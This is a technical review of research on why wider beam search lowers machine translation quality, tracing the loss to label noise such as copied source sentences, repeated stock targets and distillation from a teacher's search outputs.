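*What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) offers related evidence from a beam whose width changes from step to step. It separates English–French translations that used only partial outputs ranked in the top five from those that at some point used one ranked sixth or lower. Using the lower-ranked partial outputs tended to reduce quality compared with a fixed width of 5.

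Copies fit the pattern closely. Cohen counted 49 copies among the German translations at width 5 and 567, or 19% of the test set, at width 250. The French count rose from 41 to 358. At width 250, the average first-token gap was 3.71 for the German copies and 4.38 for the French ones, compared with 0.77 and 0.60 for all translations. A few copies did not depend on an improbable beginning, since even greedy search, which has no discrepancies, produced 23 in German and 25 in French.

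But copies made up only about 40% of the German translations at width 25 that scored worse than the greedy ones and began with a discrepancy. In summarisation and captioning, wider beams more often repeated a target from the training set word for word. The number of such summaries rose from 86 at width 5 to 224 at width 250. One repeated form, "⟨weekday⟩'s sports scoreboard", appeared once at width 5 and 19 times at width 100, although no reference summary in the test set contained it.

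The training set had 2,971 texts with this kind of summary, and 2,962 of them mentioned the relevant day. When a test text mentions a Monday, the model gives "Monday" a small probability as the first word of the summary. Once the beam keeps that word, the rest of the phrase is highly probable. At width 100, the first tokens of these summaries had an average gap of about 3.6, which makes them about 37 times less probable than the best first token.

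### A limit on discrepancies

Cohen and Beck tested whether large discrepancies cause the fall in quality by changing the search to prevent them. One version forbids any token whose gap exceeds a threshold M. The other allows only the N most probable next tokens after each partial output, without changing the overall beam width. They chose M and N on separate validation data. The thesis also reports a test on English–Chinese translation.

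| Task and score | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 250 | Width 250, limit on gap | Width 250, limit on rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, BLEU | 25.27 | 26.11 | 21.38 | 26.29 | 26.10 |
| English–French, BLEU | 40.15 | 40.83 | 35.03 | 41.06 | 41.02 |
| Summaries, ROUGE-1 | 33.56 | 34.16 | 33.23 | 34.32 | 34.32 |
| Captions, BLEU | 29.66 | 31.96 | 29.79 | 32.35 | 30.87 |
| English–Chinese, BLEU | 32.41 | 33.16 | 29.61 | 33.50 | 33.30 |

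The gap limit almost eliminated the loss at width 250 in every task. The rank limit did the same in translation and summarisation, but captions still scored more than a point below their best width. Both limits cut the German copies at width 250 from 567 to 55, although neither includes a rule about copying.

The limits are strict. For German, M was 1.5, so each token had to be at least 22% as probable as the best one. No alternative can meet that condition if the best token has a probability above 0.82. In the worked example, this limit would exclude the copy and all four translation alternatives, which would reduce beam search of any width to greedy search. The loss may therefore disappear because the search can no longer go far from the greedy output. This also prevents it from making much use of a wider beam. With the limit in place, widening the beam from 5 to 250 raised the German score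 by only 0.11 points.

### Other causes of the same pattern

The combination of improbable early tokens and probable later ones is partly a result of selection. A search for high likelihood can return an output with an improbable start only if the later tokens make up for it. Early discrepancies also leave more positions in which to recover the lost probability. This would happen with clean data too, so the pattern alone is not a sign of label noise. The drop in scores is more informative, because an output with an improbable start and a high likelihood could still be a good translation.

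The training targets behind such outputs may be correct even when the outputs are bad. "Monday's sports scoreboard" can be a reasonable summary of a page of Monday's results, but it is an error to apply it to another text that mentions Monday. The Bayes formula covers this case if w stands for any group of stereotyped targets and ε for the probability that the model gives that group on the present input. The Chinese results also show that copies don't explain every loss, since the translations contained none and still lost more than three BLEU points at width 250. Wrong targets of other kinds could still have contributed to that loss.

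Cohen suggests two biases that could also make later tokens too probable. One is exposure bias, which arises because training always supplies the correct earlier tokens, so the model is never trained to continue its own mistakes. After an odd beginning, it may assign too much probability to a familiar phrase. Exposure bias is a less natural explanation for copies when the training data contain them, because the model has then been trained to continue a copied beginning.

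Label bias arises because the probabilities of the next tokens must add up to one after every partial output, however bad it is. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) shows how the continuations of a bad candidate can then compete with those of a good one for places in the beam. A model without this requirement could give all continuations of the bad candidate very low scores. The requirement does not distort the likelihoods of a model that fits its data perfectly, because the small probability of the first token already accounts for how rare the whole output is. But if a model gives a wrong first token ten times too much probability, it cannot correct the mistake by giving every continuation a low probability.

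The results also come from older models with recurrent decoders. Cohen left the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, to later work. Testing very wide beams on large models takes a lot of compute, so *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) left out widths such as 200. A modest increase in width can still help. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), about half of 124 target languages benefited from a beam of width 7 when the NLLB-200 model translated from English.

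Cohen and Beck changed the search but not the training data. The success of their constraint is good evidence that wide beams lose quality through improbable tokens. But the constraint would work equally well whether the model had learned its bad continuations from wrong targets, from correct but stereotyped ones, or through a bias in training. Separating these causes requires training otherwise identical models on data with different amounts of noise.

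## Experiments with copied source sentences

In 2018, Ott and colleagues ran an experiment that used copied source sentences as label noise. They got the idea from their plot of sampled French translations, in which a group of English copies stood out for its very high likelihood and very low BLEU score.

The researchers had to read the samples to tell copies from harmless synonyms, because either can lower the BLEU score. For the test sentence "Should this election be decided two months after we stopped voting?", the samples formed two groups, both in good French and with fairly high likelihoods, but with very different BLEU scores. The higher-scoring group translated "election" as "élection", as in the human reference. The other used "choix" ("choice"). Because "choix" is masculine, several later words also changed form and no longer matched the reference.

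Wide beams might lower BLEU because they find good translations that differ from the single reference. To test this, Ott and colleagues collected ten more human translations for each of 500 test sentences. When they widened the beam from 5 to 200 for English–French, BLEU fell from 41.6 to 33.5 against the usual single reference and from 81.5 to 65.8 against ten. Both scores fell by about a fifth, so a shortage of references does not explain the loss. The model also translated well at width 5, where three professional translators preferred its French to the human reference in 46.4% of comparisons and the reference in 42.0%.

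Ott and colleagues also produced the decline without beam search. They drew up to 10,000 random samples per sentence and kept the most probable one. Drawing more samples raised the likelihood of the chosen output, but BLEU eventually fell. The outputs became only slightly shorter. The brevity penalty went from 0.975 with 300 samples to 0.966 with 10,000, which lowers BLEU by about 1%. The decline therefore came from the model's most probable outputs, regardless of the search method.

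### Copies in the output as the beam widens

Ott and colleagues counted copies in the output by the same rule they used for the training data. At least half of the distinct words across the two sentences must appear in both. For example, if the source and the output have 12 distinct words each, they must share at least eight.

By this rule, 2.6% of the English–French outputs were copies with greedy search, 2.9% at width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20. Copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs, so they were more common even in the greedy outputs than in the training data. Greedy search can start a copy only when the copy's first word is the most probable. Many of the sentences it copied probably began with a name or were of a kind often left untranslated in the training data.

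The rise from 2.6 to 3.5% is steady but small. If every additional copy scored zero, the loss would be only about 0.4 BLEU points. Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, found that much wider beams produced many more copies. They trained a large Transformer on the 4.5 million English–German pairs of WMT'14 without adding noise. Exact copies made up 0.4% of the outputs at width 4 and 3.8% at width 100. Partial copies, which they defined as outputs containing at least half of the source words, rose from 1.3 to 12.4%.

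BLEU fell from 25.36 to 20.56 over the same range. When Borgeaud and Emerson made the search discard partial copies, it fell from 25.43 to 22.59. Copies thus account for about two fifths of the loss at width 100. The outputs also became shorter as the beam widened, which may help explain the remaining 2.8 points.

These counts come from models trained on whatever errors the corpus happened to contain. A corpus with many copies may also have other faults, such as poor alignment or machine-translated text, and any of them could contribute to a loss from wide beams. To isolate the effect of the copies, an experiment has to vary only them.

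### Adding copies to a clean corpus

For the controlled experiment, Ott and colleagues took the news-commentary part of the WMT'17 English–German data, which has 270,000 sentence pairs and no copied source sentences. They replaced each German target with its English source at a fixed probability, the noise rate, and trained a new model for each rate. They then translated the validation set with several beam widths, including greedy search and width 20.

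A noise rate of 1% lowered BLEU at beam width 20 by 3.3 points compared with the model trained on clean data. At 10%, BLEU fell by more than half at every width except 1 (greedy search). Khayrallah and Koehn note that translation failed completely at every width when the noise rate was 50%.

The design rules out several other explanations. The experiment replaced randomly chosen targets with copies, so the affected sentences did not differ systematically from the rest in topic, length or quality. The corpus also stayed the same size. Replacement removes some good translations, but 1% of this corpus is only 2,700 pairs, and losing them could hardly lower the score by three points. The model trained on the clean corpus did not get worse with wider beams, and its BLEU score on the separate WMT'17 test set improved as the beam widened.

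The damage at 1% noise therefore depended on both the copies and the search, as expected from how beam search works. With 10% noise, the copy's first word may rank second or third, high enough for almost any beam to keep it, but usually still below the best first word of a translation, which greedy search picks. With 50% noise, the copy's first word is likely to be the most probable, so greedy search would probably pick it too.

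### What the model learned and what the search selected

A copied output could mean that the model had learned to copy too often, or that it had learned the right rate and beam search then chose copies too often. Random sampling can separate the two, because a model that matches its training data should produce copies in its samples at the same rate as in the data. Ott and colleagues therefore sampled from the models in the noise experiment and counted the copies.

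At low noise rates, the samples contained too few exact copies to match the noise rate. They also contained partial copies, although every artificial copy in the training data was exact. When Ott and colleagues counted both, using their rule of half the distinct words, the total matched the noise rate. The model had learned how often to copy but spread the probability over the exact copy and many near-copies. Ott and colleagues suggest that a smooth function such as a neural network has difficulty giving one exact string a sizeable probability without also giving some to similar strings.

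They say that the match holds in general, but it can't hold at the highest rates, where exact copies alone were more frequent in the samples than in the training data. Including partial copies could only widen the gap. The check is most informative at rates of a few per cent or less, which are also the realistic ones.

At those rates, the model did not copy too much, so the excess copies in the output came from the search. The spread over near-copies lowers the likelihood of each complete copy, but it probably weakens this effect less than that drop suggests. Copies that differ only near the end share their first words, and their combined probability helps keep that shared beginning in the beam.

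Two smaller checks also suggest that these models follow the frequencies in their data. The English–French training set contains the sentence "(The President cut off the speaker)" almost 800 times, with 36 different French translations, and the model's probabilities matched their frequencies fairly well. In another test, Ott and colleagues chose ten words and replaced every occurrence of each in the training targets with one of two substitutes, in a fixed ratio. Samples from a model trained on this data contained the substitutes in nearly the same ratio, but beam search overused the more common one.

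Beam search tries to choose the most probable output. Here that was the more common word, so the search produced it more often than it appeared in the training data. When the training data contains copied source sentences, the most probable output can be a copy, so the search overproduces copies even though they are a small minority of the data.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, provide a measure of the exaggeration. They trained Transformers on data in which between 0.1 and 50% of the examples were copies, and translated with a beam of width 5. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about 50% of the outputs were copies too. Their threshold was a word overlap above 0.9, which is much stricter than that of Ott and colleagues. (The paper speaks of overlap with the reference, presumably meaning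 the source.)

A fivefold increase is consistent with Ott and colleagues' result at the same noise rate. An English output scores close to zero against a German reference, so a score that falls by half suggests that about half of the outputs were copies.

### A larger corpus and a phrase-based comparison

Khayrallah and Koehn added copies to a much larger corpus and compared a neural system with a phrase-based one. Their clean German–English data consisted of parliamentary proceedings, news commentary and EU press releases, with about 83 million tokens per language. To make the noise, they paired German sentences from this corpus with identical copies and added these pairs in amounts equal to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the clean corpus. They kept all the clean data, so the copies made up 4.8% of all pairs at the lowest level and half at the highest.

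| Copies added, relative to clean corpus | Copies as share of all pairs | Neural system, BLEU | Phrase-based system, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 3.2 | 23.4 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

The smallest amount of noise lowered the neural system's score by more than a third and the phrase-based system's score by 0.2 points. With 20% noise added, 60% of the neural outputs for the 3,004 test sentences were identical to the source. The phrase-based systems never produced more than one exact copy.

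Counting only exact copies understates the problem, so Khayrallah and Koehn also compared the number of edits needed to turn each output into the source with the number needed to turn it into the reference. With 10% copied source sentences added, 57% of the neural system's outputs were closer to the source than to the reference. BLEU fell by 59% at that level, so wholly or partly copied outputs can account for nearly all of the loss.

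The phrase-based system probably resisted copying because it scores each phrase largely on its own. If the German original is a rare "translation" of every phrase, each copied phrase multiplies the score by another small number, and copying a whole sentence becomes extremely improbable. In a neural model, the score is multiplied by a small number only once, near the start of the copy.

A control experiment by Khayrallah and Koehn shows that identical pairs are not harmful in themselves. When they added English sentences paired with themselves, the neural system never lost more than 0.5 points, even with these pairs making up half of the data. The target in such a pair is proper English, and the network can learn to copy only when the input is English, so the pairs do little to make it copy German sentences. They also cite earlier work that added target-language sentences paired with themselves,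 together with machine-translated text. The additions improved translation between English and Romanian and between English and Turkish, and did no harm between English and German.

On held-out development data, the BLEU scores of the systems with copied German targets first rose and then fell as training continued. Khayrallah and Koehn concluded that the network was overfitting the copied part of the corpus. But the scores could also follow this pattern if the network was getting closer to the true mixture of translations and copies. It would first learn to translate, then learn that copying is an option and become more certain of each next word once a copy had begun. Beam search would then produce copies as a large share of its outputs. The sampling check of Ott and colleagues supports this second explanation at low noise rates, although Khayrallah and Koehn did not sample from their models.

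The collapse is barely visible in the training loss. If a model gives 4.8% of its probability to copying and is otherwise unchanged, the probability of each correct translation is multiplied by 0.952. This adds about 0.07 bits to the loss for a whole sentence, or about 0.003 bits per token if the sentence has 25 tokens. A developer who watched only the loss on clean development data would see nothing wrong. Khayrallah and Koehn stopped training when this loss levelled off and combined the four saved versions of the model that had the best development BLEU. If the versions saved later in training copied more, this choice reduced the reported drops in BLEU.

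Khayrallah and Koehn showed how much copies can harm a neural system in ordinary use. They did not vary the beam width, so their results do not show how much of that harm a different search would have avoided.

### Comparing the designs

The three experiments with injected copies differ in almost every technical respect.

| Experiment | Model | Translation direction | Clean data | Copies | Beam width |
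|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ott and colleagues | Convolutional | English–German | 270,000 pairs | Replace targets, up to 50% | Several, including 1 and 20 |
| Khayrallah and Koehn | Shallow recurrent | German–English | 83 million tokens per language | Added, 4.8 to 50% of all pairs | Not varied |
| Müller and Sennrich | Transformer | Several, including Arabic–German | Corpora of various sizes | Introduced with probability 0.1 to 50% | 5 |

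At a noise rate of about 10%, each study found that beam search failed on roughly half of the sentences or more. Since the studies agree, the effect probably doesn't depend on one type of network or on a small corpus. It also occurs between languages with different alphabets. In Arabic-to-German translation with 5 to 25% copies in the training data, Müller and Sennrich found that beam search scored more than ten BLEU points below a method that chooses among random samples.

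When a copy replaces a translation, the model loses a good example and gains a bad one, so either change could explain a lower score. Khayrallah and Koehn instead added copies and kept the correct translation of every German sentence in the data. The score still collapsed, so the wrong targets are enough to cause the drop.

Only Ott and colleagues varied the noise and the beam width together, so the claim that copies cause losses from *wider* beams rests mainly on their experiment. The evidence is good, since the losses grew with beam width when the training data contained copies and disappeared when it didn't. But the experiment used only one small corpus and one pair of related languages.

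The artificial noise also seems to be more harmful than the same amount of natural noise. In the small corpus, 1% of copies lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points at width 20. The natural English–French data had at least as many copies by the looser definition, but moving from greedy search to width 20 added less than one percentage point of copied outputs. This is probably because natural copies cluster in certain kinds of text. Khayrallah and Koehn mention navigation menus and copyright notices, as well as lists of country names, where a copy may even be correct. A model trained on 35.5 million pairs can learn to give copies a high probability in such text and a low one elsewhere. Random replacement removes this clue, so the model has to spread the probability of copying evenly across all sentences. Training on the small corpus may also have led the model to give its translations lower probabilities,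 which would make it easier for a copy to outrank them.

That last effect may matter even in large models. Ott and colleagues used BLEU to compare pairs of independent translations of the same sentence. Two human translations into French scored 44.5 against each other on average, while two random samples from the model scored 28.6. The German figures were 32.1 and 24.2. Ott and colleagues suggest that this excess spread in the model's samples may make copies more prominent. If so, a better model of the same noisy data would tolerate somewhat more copies.

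### Transformers and large language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Ott and colleagues' full design, with injected copies and a range of beam widths, on a Transformer or a large language model. Müller and Sennrich come closest, but they kept the width at 5. They also switched off label smoothing, a common training method that gives a little probability to every token, so their Transformers may react to copies somewhat differently from standard ones. *Error Norm Truncation* (2023) describes Transformers trained on a million English–French pairs with 10 to 50% copies added, but its purpose was to compare training methods. Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation*, reused Khayrallah and Koehn's noise types to test data filters and did not train translation systems on the noise.

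Work on language models has mostly used errors other than copying. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced 20 to 40% of the French targets with unrelated sentences, and the largest model, Llama-2 7B, lost at most two BLEU points. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) examined training on poor machine translations. Neither kind of noise favors a single output for each input, as copying does.

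One reason for the gap is that researchers now seldom use wide beams. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* tests widths only up to 7 and cites the earlier results on very wide beams as the reason. Those results came from older models, and avoiding wide beams keeps researchers from finding out whether newer models still have the problem.

There is better evidence that the search mechanism itself carries over to Transformers. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a large Transformer on data that paired English with ten other languages and tested it on twelve directions without English, such as French to German, which were absent from the training data. Widening the beam from 5 to 20 raised the share of outputs in the source language from 6.8 to 10.0% on average,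 and from 29.4 to 45.5% for French to German. In that direction, most of these outputs were nearly exact copies of the source sentence, with an average BLEU score of 85.3 against it.

The share of outputs in English, which was never the right language in these tests, rose from 15.0% to 20.3%. Yang and colleagues traced one of these outputs step by step. Its first token had a log-probability of −3.58 (a probability of about 0.03), but every later token was highly probable. The beam of width 5 dropped the English candidates after a few steps. The beam of width 20 kept them, and they ranked first by the seventh step.

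Beam search can select a copy in the same way, but label noise may not be the cause here. Yang and colleagues did not count copies in the training data. Their model was also never trained on French sentences paired with German translations, so the cause may have been uncertainty about the output language. They suspect that the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated and that it tended to give too much weight to the most recent tokens.

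Large language models make similar mistakes. *TransClean* (2026), a benchmark for extracting clean translations from their outputs, notes that when a language model writes in the wrong language, it typically uses English or the source language. Such errors can arise without wrong translation targets. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ordinary text in nine languages. They added no parallel data, although the text contained a little by chance. They tested how the model translated single words, with five worked examples in each prompt. Early in training, up to 56.3% of its answers were wrongly copied from the source word or one of the examples.

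But the model of Körner and colleagues copied first and began to translate words with no shared spelling only after about 11 billion tokens of training. From then on, wrong copies steadily declined. The noisy translation systems of Khayrallah and Koehn improved at translation first and then got worse as training went on. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests a way to distinguish the two causes of copying. Further training should reduce copying by an undertrained model, whereas copying learned from wrong targets should persist or grow.

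## Experiments with other kinds of wrong target

Noise in which the wrong targets all differ should do much less harm than an equal amount of copies, according to the arithmetic of the mixture. Khayrallah and Koehn tested several other kinds of noise with the same clean corpus, in the same study that produced the collapse from copied German sentences.

### Random, scrambled and French targets

To imitate faulty alignment, they shuffled the sentences on one side of the clean corpus, so that each German sentence was paired with a random English one. They also shuffled the words within sentences, on the German or the English side, and added pairs in which one side was French. The table gives the change in BLEU from the scores without noise, which were 27.2 for the neural system and 24.0 for the phrase-based one. The percentages are relative to the clean corpus.

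| Added pairs | Neural, 5% | Neural, 20% | Neural, 50% | Neural, 100% | Phrase-based, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned sentences | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Shuffled English words (target) | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Shuffled German words (source) | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| French targets | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| French sources | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
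| Raw web crawl | +0.2 | −2.5 | −6.3 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

Apart from the web crawl, nothing in the table lowered the neural system's score by more than 2.2 points. Segments of at most two or five words, taken from sources such as software menus and film subtitles, changed the score by −0.7 to +0.8 points. These segments are mostly correct translations, so they hardly count as noise.

Misaligned pairs are the fairest comparison with copies, since both kinds of noise consist of sentences from the clean corpus. The smallest amount of copies, 5%, lowered the score by 9.6 points. The largest amount of misaligned pairs was twenty times as big but lowered it only about a fifth as much, so over this range the pattern of the noise mattered far more than the amount.

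This is roughly what the theory predicts for high-entropy noise. Shuffled targets also have high entropy, since twenty different words can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. The theory does not explain the remaining loss of one or two points. A finite network that has to fit both translations and noise probably fits the translations slightly less well.

The results for French targets are harder to explain. Only 6.7% of the 3,004 outputs were French at the highest noise level, and 0.2% at the lowest. A German sentence has about as many French translations as English ones, so when the two kinds of target are equally common, the best French translation should be about as probable as the best English one, and roughly half of the outputs should be French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute the lower rate to a difference of domain. The French pairs came from a collection of EU publications, while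 the test sentences were news and had more in common with the clean corpus. If the network can distinguish the two kinds of text from the German sentence, the noise rate for a news sentence is far below one half.

The explanation is plausible, but Khayrallah and Koehn did not test it by adding French translations from the same domain as the clean data. Nearly all their outputs were entirely French or entirely English, which fits the idea that the first words determine the language of the rest. If every French output scored zero, the French outputs would account for about 1.8 of the 2.2 BLEU points lost.

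The raw web crawl lowered the score much more than any of the milder types of noise in it. Misaligned pairs were its most common fault, but a full dose of misaligned pairs alone lowered the score by only 1.9 points. Copies are the likelier cause. Judging by Khayrallah and Koehn's sample of the crawl, when the crawl matched the clean corpus in size, about 2% of all training pairs had identical sides, and about another 5% had German on both sides but were not identical. In the copy experiment, a 4.8% share of copies lowered the score to 17.6, close to the 17.3 with the crawl. The phrase-based system, which barely reacts to copies, gained 1.2 points from the same crawl. But the sample was small, and nobody retrained the system on the crawl without its German targets, so the match could be partly coincidence.

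### Equal amounts of noise, spread or concentrated

Arithmetic problems allow a cleaner test, because they have one right answer and a known list of possible wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small Transformers from scratch on worked solutions to mathematical problems, half of them wrong. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. With greedy search, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of 500 test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with false rules. The gap was between 10 and 17 percentage points at every size.

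A second experiment isolates the reason. Krestnikov varied the number of false rules, with one chosen at random for each problem, and measured two things in the smallest model. One was how often the correct solution got a higher average score per token than a wrong one. The other was the share of the probability that went to the correct solution when all the possible wrong ones were added together:

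share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ)]

| False rules | Correct solution scores higher than a wrong one | Share of probability on the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Adding a second false rule left the correct solution's share of the probability unchanged, but the correct solution then usually scored higher than the wrong one. When half of the probability is on errors, one rule gives a tie, while two rules leave each wrong solution with about a quarter. The trained network thus followed the formula K/(N + K), with one right answer (N = 1) and a growing number K of wrong ones. With a single false rule, the majority solution usually scored higher. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, the wrong solution scored higher in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%.

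Splitting does not fully explain the results. When random errors made up half of the data, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, compared with 48.8% against the single rule. This model, the largest of the main ones, therefore gave random errors somewhat less probability than their frequency would suggest, while the smaller ones did not on the same data. Krestnikov found no satisfactory explanation for this difference and withdrew an earlier one based on how compactly a rule can be described.

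Results from pretrained language models are less consistent. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, which found only small losses from unrelated translation targets, also corrupted the labels of two other tasks. With 40% of the targets wrong, the small Qwen2 model lost 2.1 of its 44.8 BLEU points in translation, but its accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. A review has only two possible labels, so all the wrong labels for it are the same, and 40% is close to the threshold of one half. Question answering fits this explanation less well. Its wrong answers were taken at random from other questions, yet the model's score still fell from 68.0 to 49.7, so spreading the noise over different wrong answers evidently doesn't protect every task. Some of the figures are also erratic. The larger Llama-2 model, for instance, did much worse at question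 answering with 30% noise than with 40%.

### Four patterns in one translation corpus

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, kept the amount of noise fixed and changed only how often each source and target occurred. They started with 160,000 German–English pairs from IWSLT 2014, a small research corpus, and added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total. Two of the noise sets repeated a German source 1,000 times, and two repeated an English target 1,000 times:

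- 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated target.
- 21,000 different sources, sharing just 21 unrelated targets.
- 21 sources, each with 1,000 different unrelated targets.
- 21 sources, each always with the same unrelated target.

They trained a Transformer with 42 million parameters on each noise set and one on the clean corpus, then did the same for English to German. Besides the normal test set, they used the 21 repeated sources as probe sentences and read the outputs to find "hallucinations", meaning translations with little or no relation to the source. The models trained on the first two noise sets had never seen the probe sentences, while those trained on the other two had seen each one 1,000 times.

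| Noise pattern | German–English test BLEU | German–English probe outputs | English–German test BLEU | English–German probe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations | 28.33 | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | 33.75 | 7 of 21 hallucinated | 28.61 | 3 of 21 hallucinated |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 33.26 | 9 hallucinated, 8 as verbatim training targets | 27.93 | 2 hallucinated, both verbatim |
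| Repeated sources, different targets | 34.03 | 16 looped | 28.67 | 10 looped |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 33.89 | All 21 were the wrong training target | 28.54 | All 21 were the wrong training target |

Test BLEU hardly changed under any pattern, but the probe outputs differed between patterns. When training targets were repeated, the model reproduced one word for word in 38% of the German–English cases. One model translated a sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. When sources were repeated with many targets, the output looped in 76% of cases, such as a sentence about the US that kept returning to "in the past". All the percentages are based on 21 sentences, and the effects were weaker from English to German, where only two outputs repeated a training target. The evidence is clear enough to link the loops to repeated sources, but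 the true rate of verbatim targets could easily be half or twice the measured rate.

The repeated targets are low-entropy noise, so the theory predicts that beam search will output them. Each of the 21 sentences was the target in about 0.55% of all training pairs, which is higher than the probability a model gives most long translations. Yet they barely affected results on the ordinary test set, probably again because of domain. The test sentences came from the same source as the clean data, whereas the noisy sources came from WMT'14, as did text similar to the probe sentences. For a WMT-like sentence, the training data had many wrong examples and few if any right ones. Copies in the earlier experiments were not distinguished by domain in this way, and a similar amount of them cut BLEU by half.

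Noise that pairs different sources with different targets produced seven hallucinations among the 21 German–English outputs. It also lowered the BLEU score of the probe set, measured against correct translations, from 20.6 to 12.9, almost the same as with repeated targets (12.8). Such noise has high entropy and so should leave the most probable output unchanged, but this prediction assumes that a correct translation keeps a sizeable share of the probability. When nearly all examples of a kind are wrong, the model learns that the target has little to do with the source, and a search then returns a generic sentence that is common in the target language, such as the hallucinated output "the us, in particular, is not alone."

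The loops probably have a similar cause. For the 21 repeated sources, the model had seen 1,000 unrelated targets, none of them correct, so it could only learn what English sentences look like in general. Raunak and colleagues suggest that having to produce different outputs from one input makes the part of the network that generates the output unstable. They leave a proper test of this to later work and do not compare beam widths.

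### Training on a teacher's search outputs

Errors that a search selects can also end up in new training data. In sequence-level knowledge distillation, developers train a large "teacher" model, use it to translate the source side of the training corpus, and train a smaller "student" on these translations instead of the original targets. The student needs less compute to run and is usually better than a model of the same size trained on the original data. But if 10% of the teacher's training data is copies and its search produces 50% copies, as in the experiment by Müller and Sennrich, the student's data has a noise rate of 50%.

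Raunak and colleagues tested the first half of this process. They used their German–English models to translate the 160,000 clean training sentences with a beam width of 5, and counted suspected hallucinations automatically. They counted a translation if it was among the 1% least similar in meaning to their sources and either occurred for several different sources or contained far more repetition than its source.

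| Targets for the student | Suspected hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Original human translations | 41 |
| Teacher without added noise | 120 |
| Teacher with different sources, different targets | 119 |
| Teacher with different sources, repeated targets | 688 |
| Teacher with repeated sources, different targets | 124 |
| Teacher with repeated sources, repeated targets | 136 |

Only the repeated-target noise raised the count much above that of a teacher without added noise. The 688 cases are only 0.4% of the sentences, but the method could flag at most about 1,600. The method also missed most loops, because few of them were in the bottom 1% for similarity. Some of the flagged sentences may be correct, since a short phrase can be the right translation of several sources.

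The researchers also tested random sampling for back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by translating text from the target language. They sampled translations of a million English sentences from the WMT'17 data. With repeated-target noise, 176,184 outputs occurred for more than one source, compared with 7,592 when all the noisy targets differed. Random samples reflect the model's own probabilities, without any effect from search, so the model had put roughly 17% of its probability on the 21 stock sentences for this kind of text, somewhat more than the 12% of training pairs that contained them.

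Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, also trained student models. They used five translation directions with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each and added no noise. For each direction, they compared a student with a baseline of the same size, trained for the same number of steps on the original targets. In the main experiment, the teacher generated the student's targets with greedy search.

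The students translated better than the baselines on average but made more of certain severe errors. One was extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full training target when given no more than three quarters of the source. Among the training targets that each model reproduced exactly, this was 57% more common in students than in baselines. This is surprising because the teachers had reproduced only 18.4% of the original targets, so most of them never appeared in the students' training data. Students also learned new errors of this kind from the teachers' translations. One added the name of a website, "AmarillasLatinas.net", to a phrase about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic, even when the source did not mention it.

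Looping outputs were 31% more common in students, although the figure varied widely and there was no increase in Polish-to-English translation. Outputs that a model gave for at least five different sources, the symptom of repeated-target noise, were about 14% more common. All these errors are rare. In English-to-German translation, for example, 0.021% of the student's outputs looped, compared with 0.014% of the baseline's.

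At the same time, the students did better than both teachers and baselines on training sentences whose original targets were poor. Dankers and Raunak call this "amplified denoising". The teacher seldom reproduces a badly matched target and usually outputs something closer to a translation, so the student learns from cleaner data. One possible explanation for both findings is that search removes some wrong targets and keeps others. A mismatched target that occurs once would have too little probability for the search to return it, so it would disappear from the student's data. A wrong target that the teacher has memorised, or one that many sources share, would remain and might become more frequent. This is a conjecture, because Dankers and Raunak did not sort their examples by how often the wrong targets recurred.

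Dankers and Raunak also found that more search can reduce bad output. When the teacher used beam search instead of greedy search, the students looped less, in some cases less than the baselines. Extractive memorisation also fell, though less consistently, while repeated outputs declined only slightly and stayed well above the baseline. Translation quality dropped a little from English to German and stayed about the same from French to German. Dankers and Raunak therefore advise against greedy search for distillation. Beam search may reduce looping because it can keep a version that ends the sentence, whereas greedy search cannot leave a loop as long as repetition is the most probable next step. Such loops are search errors, unlike copies and stock sentences with a high likelihood. The beams in this experiment were also far narrower than those at which copies had come to dominate the output.

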